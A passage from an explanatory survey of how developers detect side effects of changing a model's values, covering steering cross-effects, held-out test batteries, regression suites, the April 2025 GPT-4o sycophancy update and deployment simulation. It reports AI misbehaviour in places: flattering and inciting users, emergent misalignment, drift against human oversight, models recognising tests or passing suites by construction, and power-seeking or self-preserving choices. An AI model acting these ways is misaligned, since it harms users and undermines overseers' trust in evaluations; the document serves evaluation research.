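The effects of steering should be easier to predict than those of training, because the developer knows exactly what will be added to the activations. Ong and colleagues measured steering's side effects on 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered towards each behaviour at five strengths, collected answers to 96 prompts ranging from coding requests to borderline harmful ones, and had a judge score every answer for all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 answers per model. The result is a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column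 for each measured one.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, which amounts to 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's four-point scale. Random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007 points. Steering the smallest model towards clear explanations of policy produced its largest side effect, a rise of 1.09 points in taking the initiative.

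Cosine similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, even with the best of several corrections for each model. One reason is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while the effects can differ. Steering the 4-billion-parameter Gemma towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. They had the same sign in the rest, so asymmetry can't fully explain why cosine similarity predicted the effects poorly.

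The finding is closer to that of Liu and colleagues than it first appears, because their rank correlation of 0.45 is about 0.20 when squared. Similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, did even worse, with almost no relation to how much steering changed refusals.

The size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour is measured. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviours are easy to disturb whatever the developer steers towards. Ranking behaviours by how much they had moved in earlier steering experiments was better at finding the largest effects than Ong and colleagues' forecasting method.

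Predicting the direction requires information about both behaviours. Ong and colleagues collected up to about 2,000 ordinary answers from each unsteered model and used them to fit two things. The first is a matrix *W* that predicts the activations four or five layers after the steering point from those at the steering point. The second is a *probe* for each behaviour, a list of weights, *r*, that predicts the judge's score from the later activations. The forecast effect of steering with vector *v* is then

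(W v) · r

A positive result means the measured behaviour should become stronger. Suppose *W* changes nothing, the steering vectors are (1, 0) for honesty and (0, 1) for tact, and the probes are (0.8, 0.3) for honesty and (−0.2, 0.9) for tact. Steering towards honesty should then lower tact by 0.2 units, and steering towards tact should raise honesty by 0.3. The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors is 0, so someone relying on it would expect neither effect.

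For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted would be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The researchers also left out all measurements for a steered behaviour and used the method to rank its side effects. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Copying the measured effects of the most similar steering vector did better, at 0.47 to 0.52, but this requires someone to have already measured a matrix of side effects.

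Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and applied the probes to the real change in activations, the forecasts hardly improved. The results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise well in ordinary text. The probes were trained using an LLM judge, whose rankings agreed well with a human rater's on only four of the fifteen behaviours checked.

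### Why ability is easier to forecast

Forecasts of task performance can be much more accurate. *TuneAhead* predicts a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score after fine-tuning from properties of the dataset, such as its size and repetitiveness, and measurements from a short trial run. Its developers used more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs. On 370 runs held out for testing, the typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95% of predictions were within three points of the true score.

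This method predicts one score that the developer chose in advance, for one model with a long record of earlier runs, and it uses a trial run that shows how training begins. Someone forecasting side effects lacks these advantages. Building a similar record for values would take hundreds of fixes, each tested on a long list of behaviours.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the SAE-based Transferability Score, which comes closer to forecasting side effects because it covers subjects outside the training data. The researchers put worked solutions from a mathematics dataset into the prompt and recorded the 100 SAE features that changed most. Of these, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after real fine-tuning. They then measured how strongly questions in other subjects involve the 100 features recorded from the prompt. The resulting score had a correlation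 above 0.7 with how much the model's exam results changed in each subject.

The method forecasts the size of a change but not its direction. Size was enough here because training on mathematics lowered results in nearly every subject, by up to 12 points in engineering. The correlations were calculated on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to make them higher. With reinforcement learning, the correlation was low, mainly because worked solutions in a prompt poorly predicted which features this kind of training changes. The side effects of value interventions are harder to forecast because their direction varies from one behaviour to the next and because developers often use reinforcement learning.

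### Traits nobody thought to define

Persona vectors, probes and test questions reveal only the traits someone has chosen to look for. A developer who screens a dataset for sycophancy, dishonesty and malice would not find out that training on it makes the model talk as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Ye and colleagues consider the space of possible side effects too large to check.

A developer could define far more traits to screen for. After recording a dataset's activations, the developer can compare them with another thousand vectors using very little compute. But at the usual 5% threshold, a thousand comparisons would produce about fifty false alarms for a dataset that changes nothing, so the developer would need to check each alarm again on fresh data.

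The list may also not need to be complete, because a trait that nobody defined will often change along with some that are on the list. In the steering experiments, a single pattern, roughly a tendency to elaborate or to be brief, accounted for about 64% of the variation across all the side effects. This is least reassuring for rare and serious effects. About half of the significant side effects stayed much the same after the researchers removed the main pattern, and safety behaviours fitted into the overall structure differently in the two model families.

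Methods that find their own categories answer the objection more directly. Bhalla and colleagues found invented links without having to suspect them first. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) does something similar by breaking a training set's gradients into a small number of shared directions. The clearest directions correspond to recognisable types of task, and adding them to the model steers its behaviour. But types of task are not the same as values, and both methods still need someone to look through the results and recognise a problem, which would be easy to miss under a label such as "old-fashioned spelling".

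A developer can add a dataset's average activations to the running model and then ask the altered model anything, so this method needs no categories. Wang, Xu and colleagues asked only about preferences and safety problems they already expected. A harder test would check whether the altered model shows the hidden side effects in the datasets from Ye and colleagues.

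## Held-out case batteries and open-ended searches for shifts

After changing a model, developers can test its behavior directly instead of predicting it. Most often they give the old and new versions a *held-out case battery*, a set of test cases kept out of training. They can also collect answers from both versions and search for differences without deciding in advance what to look for.

### What to put in a battery

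Consider again the invented chat model whose developers trained it to stop telling white lies. A battery for that fix could contain cases like these:

| Kind of case | Example |
|---|---|
| New cases of the target | A user asks for an opinion on a dull wedding speech. |
| Close neighbours | A user's sister asks what the user has told the model about her. |
| Distant moral domains | A manager asks the model to rank job applicants by age. |
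| Value conflicts | A dying man asks whether his late wife knew of his affair, and the model has read her diary. |
| Matched pairs | A novelist asks if her book is boring. In one version she can still revise it; in the other it is already in the shops. |

The new target cases show whether the fix works beyond the training examples. Keeping a confidence is a close neighbour because it also involves holding back the truth. Distant domains belong in the battery because side effects can appear there too. For example, training models for warmth made them worse at medical questions. Cases where values conflict, like the scenarios Liu and colleagues built from pairs of values, can reveal a change in priorities that doesn't show when only one value is at stake.

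In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind ran a check of this kind on an attempt to improve moral judgment. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged better. The researchers then tested it on three benchmarks made from other material.

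On ambiguous dilemmas, swapping the order of the two options changed the original model's verdict 14.3% of the time and the trained model's 6.6% of the time. But the trained model sided with both parties to a quarrel, depending on who told the story, almost as often as the original (44.0%, against 45.3%). It also accepted a user's framing of a problem more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%) and picked the right moral for a fable less often (53.4%, down from 56.5%). Testing only the effect of option order would have missed these weaknesses. The researchers trained no control model on unrelated material, so fine-tuning in general may have caused part of these changes.

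### Matched pairs

The two cases in a matched pair differ in one feature. A good model's answer should usually change if that feature matters morally and stay the same otherwise. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) contrasts "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" with a version about saving your public face, and has the model supply the next word. It also includes neutral sentences on subjects such as summer weather in Paris. If a fix changes the neutral completions as much as the moral ones, it has probably altered how the model completes sentences in general, not its moral judgment in particular.

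*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) measures the effect of a morally relevant feature as the probability that the model breaks a rule in the altered case minus the probability in the base case. Suppose a model would smuggle an illegal medicine 20% of the time for a stranger and 32% of the time for its user's child, an effect of 12 percentage points. After a fix, the figures are 20% and 21%, so the effect is 1 point. The model has almost stopped giving weight to family ties, but a battery with only the stranger case would show no change.

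One study tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas and on variants that spelled out the consequences, described the suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close. In most of the models, each kind of variant made rule-breaking 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. Spelling out the consequences had the largest effect on most models, whereas changing the relationship had the largest effect on the 132 people in a small survey. A model that agreed with people on the base cases did not necessarily shift in the same cases as they did, so a battery needs to include both the base cases and their variants.

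The effect of irrelevant features is hard to test because models sometimes give different verdicts on the same case. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When they changed a trivial detail, such as the weather, or added or removed a sentence, four models changed their verdicts 7.5% of the time. When they asked about the unchanged post three times, the models gave differing verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases. They conclude that the small edits had little effect beyond noise.

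That conclusion is probably too generous to the models. The noise figure counts a case if any of three verdicts differs, but the 7.5% compares a single verdict with the model's usual one. One repeat of the unchanged post would differ from the usual verdict less often than three repeats would differ from one another, so noise probably doesn't account for all of the 7.5%.

Larger changes in presentation had clear effects. Retelling the same facts from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%, and moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. If developers reword their instructions between testing the old model and the new one, the rewording could easily have a bigger effect than the fix.

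### What "held out" has to mean

A battery should exclude more than exact duplicates of the training examples. A case can be held out by wording, meaning it doesn't paraphrase a training example, or by scenario, meaning the situation is new. Holding out a whole domain is stricter still. If the training conversations were all about creative work, the battery would cover cooking, medicine or money. A model can pass cases that are new only in wording by repeating what it learned to do in a familiar situation, so only new scenarios and domains show how far the effects of training have spread.

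Overlap between training and test cases can hide a shift. Suppose a model keeps confidences 90% of the time, and honesty training lowers this to 72%, except on medical secrets, where it stays at 90% because the developers included some conversations about them in the training. If 60% of the test cases are about medical secrets, the overall score is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 72 = 82.8%. The measured fall is 7.2 points, although the fall on all other cases is 18 points.

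A leak can also make a side effect look larger. A model trained on insecure code will probably write malware more readily, but that is close to what it was taught. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted 3,202 test items into 15 subjects and, for each fine-tuned model, removed the items on its training subject. They reported no result for behaviours with fewer than 100 items left.

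Test cases can also leak into training after the first round of testing. If developers read the failed cases and write training conversations to correct them, those cases are no longer held out. The developers need a separate set of cases that nobody looks at while working on the fix.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a fault appears in 5% of the old model's answers and 9% of the new one's. If the rates are *p* and *q* and each model answers *n* independent cases, the standard error of the difference is

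√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

With 200 cases per model, the counts are 10 and 18 and the standard error of the change is 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the change runs from −1 to +9 points, so the rise could be noise. With 1,000 cases per model, the counts are 50 and 90, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the interval runs from +1.8 to +6.2 points, so the rise is clear.

Giving both models the same cases can make a change easier to detect. Suppose that with 200 cases, eight of the old model's ten failures recur among the new model's 18. The new model does worse on ten cases and better on two. If each of those twelve changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the same counts that looked like noise are now mild evidence of a real change.

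The cases also have to be independent. Ten answers to each of 100 questions give less information than one answer to each of 1,000 questions, because a model that fails a question once will often fail it again. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole questions instead of single answers when they calculate the confidence interval.

Testing many behaviours also makes false alarms more likely. If a fix changes nothing and its developers test 66 values at the 5% level, they should expect 66 × 0.05 = 3.3 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 97%. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/66, or about 0.0008. The rise from 5% to 9% on 1,000 cases would still be significant, since chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 2,000 tries.

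This threshold is strict enough to miss many real effects, and the *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is less strict. The developers rank the results from the least to the most likely to arise by chance, then find the last one whose probability is at most 0.05 × (rank / 66). They report that result and every one before it. On average, at most 5% of the results they report will be false alarms, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

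If a test of *n* independent cases finds no failures, a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n* is still plausible. With a true rate of *r*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nr) and drops to 5% when *nr* is about 3. After 200 cases without a failure, the fault could still appear in 1.5% of answers, and after 1,000, in 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million similar conversations.

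### An instrument with known precision

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies this kind of statistics to a real battery. A *disposition* here is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests, and drift is a change in it. The battery has 30 self-interest questions, which test whether the model turns down money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Another 30 questions test whether it accepts human oversight, and 35 items are harmful requests. Each self-interest and oversight question comes in six wordings, and a language model classifies the answers as aligned or not aligned.

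Kaplan first measured how much the battery's results vary when the model hasn't changed. Every version of every model answered the whole battery twice, so the true difference between the two runs was zero. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

For the next check, Kaplan made changes of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, replacing between none and all of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. When the model answered without reasoning, self-interested answers became more common as the harmful share grew. Compared with a model trained only on correct answers, it gave the aligned answer 5 percentage points less often when 25% of the training answers were harmful, 15 points less often at 50%, and 43 points less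 often at 100%.

Kaplan uses the noise to calculate the smallest drift that the battery would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this drift is about 3 points when Qwen reasons before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. Halving the detectable drift would take four times as many questions. A better judge would barely help, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness.

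Kaplan tested whether the results held for another subject by training both models on risky financial advice and comparing them with models trained on prudent answers to the same questions. Llama gave the aligned answer on self-interest 41 points less often after training on the risky advice. For Qwen with reasoning on, the difference was 6 points, and it was no longer distinguishable from noise when Kaplan excluded answers that took no position.

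The comparison with prudent advice matters because training on good advice can also change a model. After training on correct medical answers, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 points lower than before any fine-tuning. The prudent answers are an imperfect control because a different model wrote them, so they may also differ in style.

Kaplan's pilot run shows how an overall score can miss a shift. Across the seven dispositions it covered, harmful training lowered the average rate of aligned answers by 2.6 points, well within noise, but the rate for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points. The most striking of several noisy results is often partly luck, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment instead of reusing the old ones. On the new questions, the rate for self-interest fell by 12 points.

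The same model can also pass or fail depending on whether it reasons before answering. After training on data that was 75% harmful, Qwen gave the aligned answer only 1 point less often than the control when it reasoned first, but 30 points less often when it didn't. About 256 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning hid roughly four-fifths of the drift. Kaplan suggests either that the training mainly changed the model's direct answers, since the examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning lets its earlier safety training take effect. Many users turn reasoning off to save time and money, so a battery should test both settings. It would still miss a change that appears only when the model doesn't recognise a test.

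### The usual questions about emergent misalignment

Studies of emergent misalignment often use eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' original study. An LLM judge scores each answer, and researchers report the share that the judge marks as misaligned. Kaplan points out that these questions provide only eight independent cases, however many answers a researcher collects. Published rates are often below 1%, and reliably distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

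Answers that seem misaligned also may not show that a model has acquired broadly bad aims. A model may give dangerous advice because fine-tuning has made it less capable. A model trained on fiction may answer a serious question about scuba diving with a story, which a judge could mark as misaligned.

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to separate these possibilities. It scores eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, using about 400 items for each, minus any on the training subject. It also tests general ability, and they flag a result if ability falls by more than 5 percentage points while misbehaviour rises. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets, and for twelve of the datasets they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The model whose behaviour worsened most, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly 7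 points of ability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

Models with the same score on the eight questions often misbehaved in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and training on one set of wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31, but the average score on the usual questions was zero in both cases.

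The scale makes the rise in deception look larger than it is. The original models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the relevant items, so a rise of 0.31 of the remaining distance to 100% is roughly 9 to 17 percentage points. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

The eight questions still give a fair idea of how much a model has changed overall, since their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average change across EMERGE's behaviours. But a clean score on them can't show that a well-meant fix is harmless. Neither could a clean score on EMERGE, which doesn't test whether a model is tactful or keeps confidences.

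### Searching without a fixed list

Pope and colleagues look for differences between an original model and a changed one without choosing the behaviours first. Their search works as follows:

1. They group prompts by subject, and both models answer all of them under the same settings.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 answers from each version and writes a short statement of how they differ.
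3. A second language model receives that statement and one new answer at a time, without knowing which version wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the statement's description of the original model.
4. A statistical test checks whether these ratings separate the two versions better than chance, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied across all the statements.
5. A language model sorts the surviving statements into themes for a person to read.

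The third step uses answers to different prompts from those in the second. Otherwise, a quirk of one prompt could both lead to a statement and appear to confirm it.

To test the search, they instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a music lover or a Buddhist, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, the search identified the persona from unrelated prompts, and on average 65% of the unrelated prompt groups revealed it. Instructions like these tend to have strong effects, so the test provides little evidence about subtle ones. Some personas also showed in few of the groups. Opposition to LGBTQ rights, for example, showed in only 10%, probably because the model was reluctant to express it.

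They then searched for the side effects of three real interventions. The table shows how many statements passed the test, averaged over three runs and rounded. The headings give the number tested.

| Intervention | Personality prompts (135) | Sentences to complete (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 |
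| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 1 |

*Reasoning distillation* trains a model on step-by-step solutions written by a stronger one, here a Llama model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The trained model reasoned more explicitly, as intended. It also rejected harm and deception more consistently and supported human supervision, whereas the original sometimes considered secrecy or gaining power. Pope and colleagues suspect that distillation passed on the effects of DeepSeek's training in good conduct along with its reasoning.

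*Knowledge editing* rewrites facts directly in a model's parameters. The researchers edited ten facts, including an eighteenth-century theatre director's place of death, which they changed to Tirana, Albania. Afterwards the model tended to describe entertainers as political figures, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. It also turned casual conversations into psychological assessments and was more willing to justify deception. Results on a standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, so the test would have given little warning.

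*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge of a subject, here the Harry Potter books. None of the 135 statements about personality was confirmed, which suggests that the search doesn't report spurious differences every time it is run. When finishing sentences from Wikipedia, though, the model left blanks or gave vague or wrong information slightly more often.

### Choosing between a list and a search

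The search can find changes that nobody would put in a battery, such as a sudden focus on Albania. But its results depend on the choice of prompts as much as a battery's do. If the search had used only the personality prompts, it would have found no side effects from unlearning.

It is also poor at finding rare faults. If a fault rises from 5% to 9% of answers, it will appear on average in one of the 20 answers from the old model and about two of the 20 from the new one. A language model reading them would be unlikely to mention it. Even with a perfect statement and a perfect judge, the 400 test answers used for each statement about unlearning, 200 from each version, would be too few to distinguish the rise from noise. A battery of 1,000 cases would detect it, but only if someone had thought to test for that fault.

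An open-ended search is cheaper than a battery at first. Pope and colleagues paid about $0.09 in model fees per statement, so the 200 statements for one intervention cost around $18, plus the computing needed to generate the answers. A battery with 1,000 cases for each of 66 values has 66,000 cases, which someone has to write and check, and it requires 132,000 answers from the two versions. The developers can reuse the cases on later versions if they keep them out of training.

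False alarms are harder to interpret in a search, even when the statistics limit their number. A statement survives if it helps a judge tell the versions apart, but part of it can still be false. "The new model is blunter and less honest" could survive because the model is blunter, even if it is no less honest. The results also depend on the judge. When the researchers replaced theirs with each of two other models, the average number of surviving statements about knowledge editing fell from 29 to 14 and 17. They also used no control model.

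None of the three interventions was meant to change a moral value, so it is unclear how well the search would work on one that was. Developers could sensibly use the search to find new cases for the battery. If it suggested that the white-lie model now volunteers private details, they could write new cases about keeping confidences and run them on the original model, the fixed model and a control.

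## Regression suites and tests before release

A *regression suite* is a fixed set of tests that developers rerun on every new version of a model to catch known faults that have returned or worsened. A held-out case battery can be added to one. Once the developers of the white-lie model have written their cases about keeping confidences, they can run them on every later version, whatever that version was meant to change.

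### What the idea owes to software testing

Regression suites come from software engineering, where a regression is a fault in something that used to work. Suppose an online shop charges customers twice if they press the payment button twice. A programmer corrects the code and writes a test that presses the button twice and checks that there is only one charge. The programmer adds the test to a suite that runs automatically after every change to the program. If somebody rewrites the payment page a year later and brings the fault back, the test fails and the team learns about the fault before it reaches customers.

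This works well for ordinary programs because the same input normally gives the same output. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their test results vary even when the model hasn't changed. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) gave one model the same 150 mathematics problems ten times. Its accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by three points or more. A developer who treated a three-point fall as a regression would have had several false alarms. When Arnob compared the runs problem by problem with a paired statistical test, none of the differences counted as a change.

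Programmers can also change parts of a program separately. Someone who rewrites the payment page can look up which other parts use that code and concentrate the testing there. A model's behaviours share the same parameters, so its developers can't safely skip any part of the suite. Repairs to a model are harder to contain too. A programmer can often correct a few faulty lines without changing the rest, but training a model until it passes an honesty test it had failed is another value intervention, which may have side effects of its own.

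What counts as passing is also less clear. Software that charges a customer twice for one purchase has plainly failed, but no particular number of flattering answers in a thousand makes a model unfit for release. Developers can test against a written standard, as OpenAI does with a suite that measures how well models follow its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. But OpenAI revises the Model Spec as it finds new cases. An answer that failed under the old wording may pass under the new wording, so developers have to rescore the old model before comparing it with the new one.

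If a regression test allows each version to score up to two points below the last, scores can fall ten points over five releases without failing the test. Comparing every version with a fixed older model, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the cumulative decline.

### How laboratories use their suites

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks. The company also monitors models during training and internal use, simulates their deployment, and runs adversarial audits, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. Only the fixed tests are a regression suite in the usual sense, but the other methods can supply new cases for it.

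Faults seen in real use are an obvious source of regression tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, then wrote adversarial tests based on the failures. It found that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This matters because a model can improve on a test without improving elsewhere, as Anthropic found when it trained a model on near copies of its own misconduct test.

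thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, accepts this kind of repeated correction if it helps developers find the underlying problem, but calls patching one fault after another "sitting on a time bomb". A regression suite can encourage patching, since each failed test invites a fix for that test. It can also help to expose the practice. If every fix passes its own new cases while older cases in the same area keep failing again, the developers have probably not found the cause.

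Companies publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, usually alongside scores for earlier versions. A worse score doesn't automatically stop a release. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, which was more honest than Opus 4.7 but fell for scams more easily. No test can determine whether that trade-off is a good one, and the answer may depend on whether a customer wants a negotiating agent or a research assistant.

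nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, raises a more basic objection to how a company uses its suite. The system card under discussion describes running the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide the training. If the company continues until most of the tests pass, the released model will pass them by construction, and its passing is then much weaker evidence that it is well aligned.

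Chance alone can produce some of this effect. Suppose ten snapshots all show a fault in 5% of their answers. If the developers test each on 200 independent cases and release the one with the best score, that snapshot will typically appear to have a fault rate of about 2.6%, although it is no better than the others. Testing it again on fresh cases would correct the estimate, but fresh cases of the same kind would not help if training had taught the model to behave well only in situations that resemble the suite.

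Outsiders can rarely check how a company has chosen and used its tests. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described an attempt to change this. Staff from Transluce, an independent research organisation, are due to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the scope and quality of its internal tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

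### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can do well on a company's tests and still have a serious fault that the company knew was possible. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

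The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI normally tests such changes separately before merging them into one model, and each of these had looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for the kind of answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, testing each change alone could not have ruled out the problem.

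OpenAI also tested the combined model. The results of its offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them more to track general progress than to block a launch.

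Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, its Model Spec discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process.

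OpenAI weighed favourable numbers against a few people's unease and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it partly measured user approval, which the training had just rewarded. A flattering model will tend to do well on both the test and the training reward. The same problem can arise with any fix if the developers judge it by a measure close to the one they trained on.

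Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It planned to let some users opt in to testing new models early, and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

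The new sycophancy tests are a standard addition to a regression suite, because they permanently check for a fault that reached users. The commitment to heed testers' impressions is harder to assess, because OpenAI doesn't give figures for how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they often did, blocking every release that made testers uneasy would stop many good ones, and the decision to go ahead in April was less careless than it looks in hindsight.

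### Replaying real conversations

A suite contains cases that somebody thought to write, and people use models in ways that nobody thought of. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tests a new model on what people have really asked. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Take conversations that users had with an earlier model, after removing identifying details.
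2. Cut each conversation off just before one of the model's answers.
3. Have the new model write that answer instead.
4. Estimate how often each kind of undesired behaviour appears in the new answers.

Williams and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary tests are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur in use: they cover too few situations, the situations are not typical, and models can generally recognise them as tests. Using real conversations helps with all three. It also gives each fault roughly the weight it will have in practice, whereas a suite might contain 500 cases about a situation that almost never arises.

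Testing a finished model is a form of detection, although OpenAI calls the results forecasts because they come before release. A developer could estimate the side effects of a fix in ordinary use by replaying the same conversations with the model before the fix, the model after it and a control model.

The main result of Williams and colleagues' study of GPT-5.4 is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a category of behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time. This figure covers only categories whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For example, a behaviour that used to appear in 20 of every 100,000 answers would count only if it later appeared in at least 30, or in 13 or fewer.

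This 92% accuracy is much better than that of forecasts made from training data or activations, but the comparison is unfair because those forecasts are made without testing the finished model. The 92% also excludes smaller changes, whose direction is hardest to predict, and a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change enough to be counted. How impressive the figure is depends on how many categories moved each way. If 80% of them had become rarer, predicting a decrease every time would have been right 80% of the time.

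Replaying a recorded conversation tests only the new model's next answer. The user's earlier messages were replies to the old model, which might have been blunter or warmer. Suppose a new model encourages a user's bad business plan a little more at every turn, until the user resigns from their job. A replay may miss this build-up because the earlier answers in the conversation came from the old model, which urged caution. Users may also ask for different things once the model changes.

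Models that use tools are harder to test because the tool results recorded from the old model may not fit the new model's actions. If the old model opened one file and the new one asks for another, the test has to simulate the second file's contents.

The conversations are private, so few people outside the company can repeat the work. OpenAI acknowledges that this leaves the laboratories holding the most informative evidence, and has looked into whether outside evaluators could use public conversations instead. Public conversations may come from different kinds of users, which would matter most for faults that appear mainly in personal or confidential conversations.

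OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a complement to targeted tests and adversarial testing. It can't replace them. With GPT-4o, for example, replaying ordinary conversations would probably have produced many flattering answers, but someone would still have had to look for flattery. An open-ended search like the one by Pope and colleagues could help with this.

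### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

If a fault appears once in a million answers, replaying 100,000 conversations will probably miss it. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller sample.

The method relies on differences in how likely questions are to bring out a harmful answer. The researchers first estimate that probability for each question, in some cases by collecting many answers and counting the harmful ones. A question that gets a harmful answer once in 3,000 attempts would look safe if the model answered it only once. The researchers then use the riskiest questions in the sample to examine how the highest risk grows as the number of questions increases.

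They found that this growth follows a power law. If *p* is the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest of *n* questions, then approximately

−ln p = c × n^(−b)

where *c* and *b* are constants that the researchers fit to the riskiest questions in the sample. Here is an invented example in which −ln *p* halves whenever the number of questions grows tenfold:

| Number of questions | −ln p | Risk for the worst question |
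|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 questions could fit the first two rows and calculate the others. One sample is enough because the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 questions roughly approximates the riskiest of 100. In this example, the highest risk among the 1,000 questions would be 1.8%, but 100,000 questions would probably include one that gets a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

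Anthropic's researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information, such as how to make harmful chemicals. They extrapolated from small samples to samples up to several orders of magnitude larger, for instance from 900 questions to 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 would therefore count as correct if the true risk was anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Forecasts with this wide a margin are still useful for telling a negligible risk from a serious one.

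They also predicted how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option on the worst of many multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

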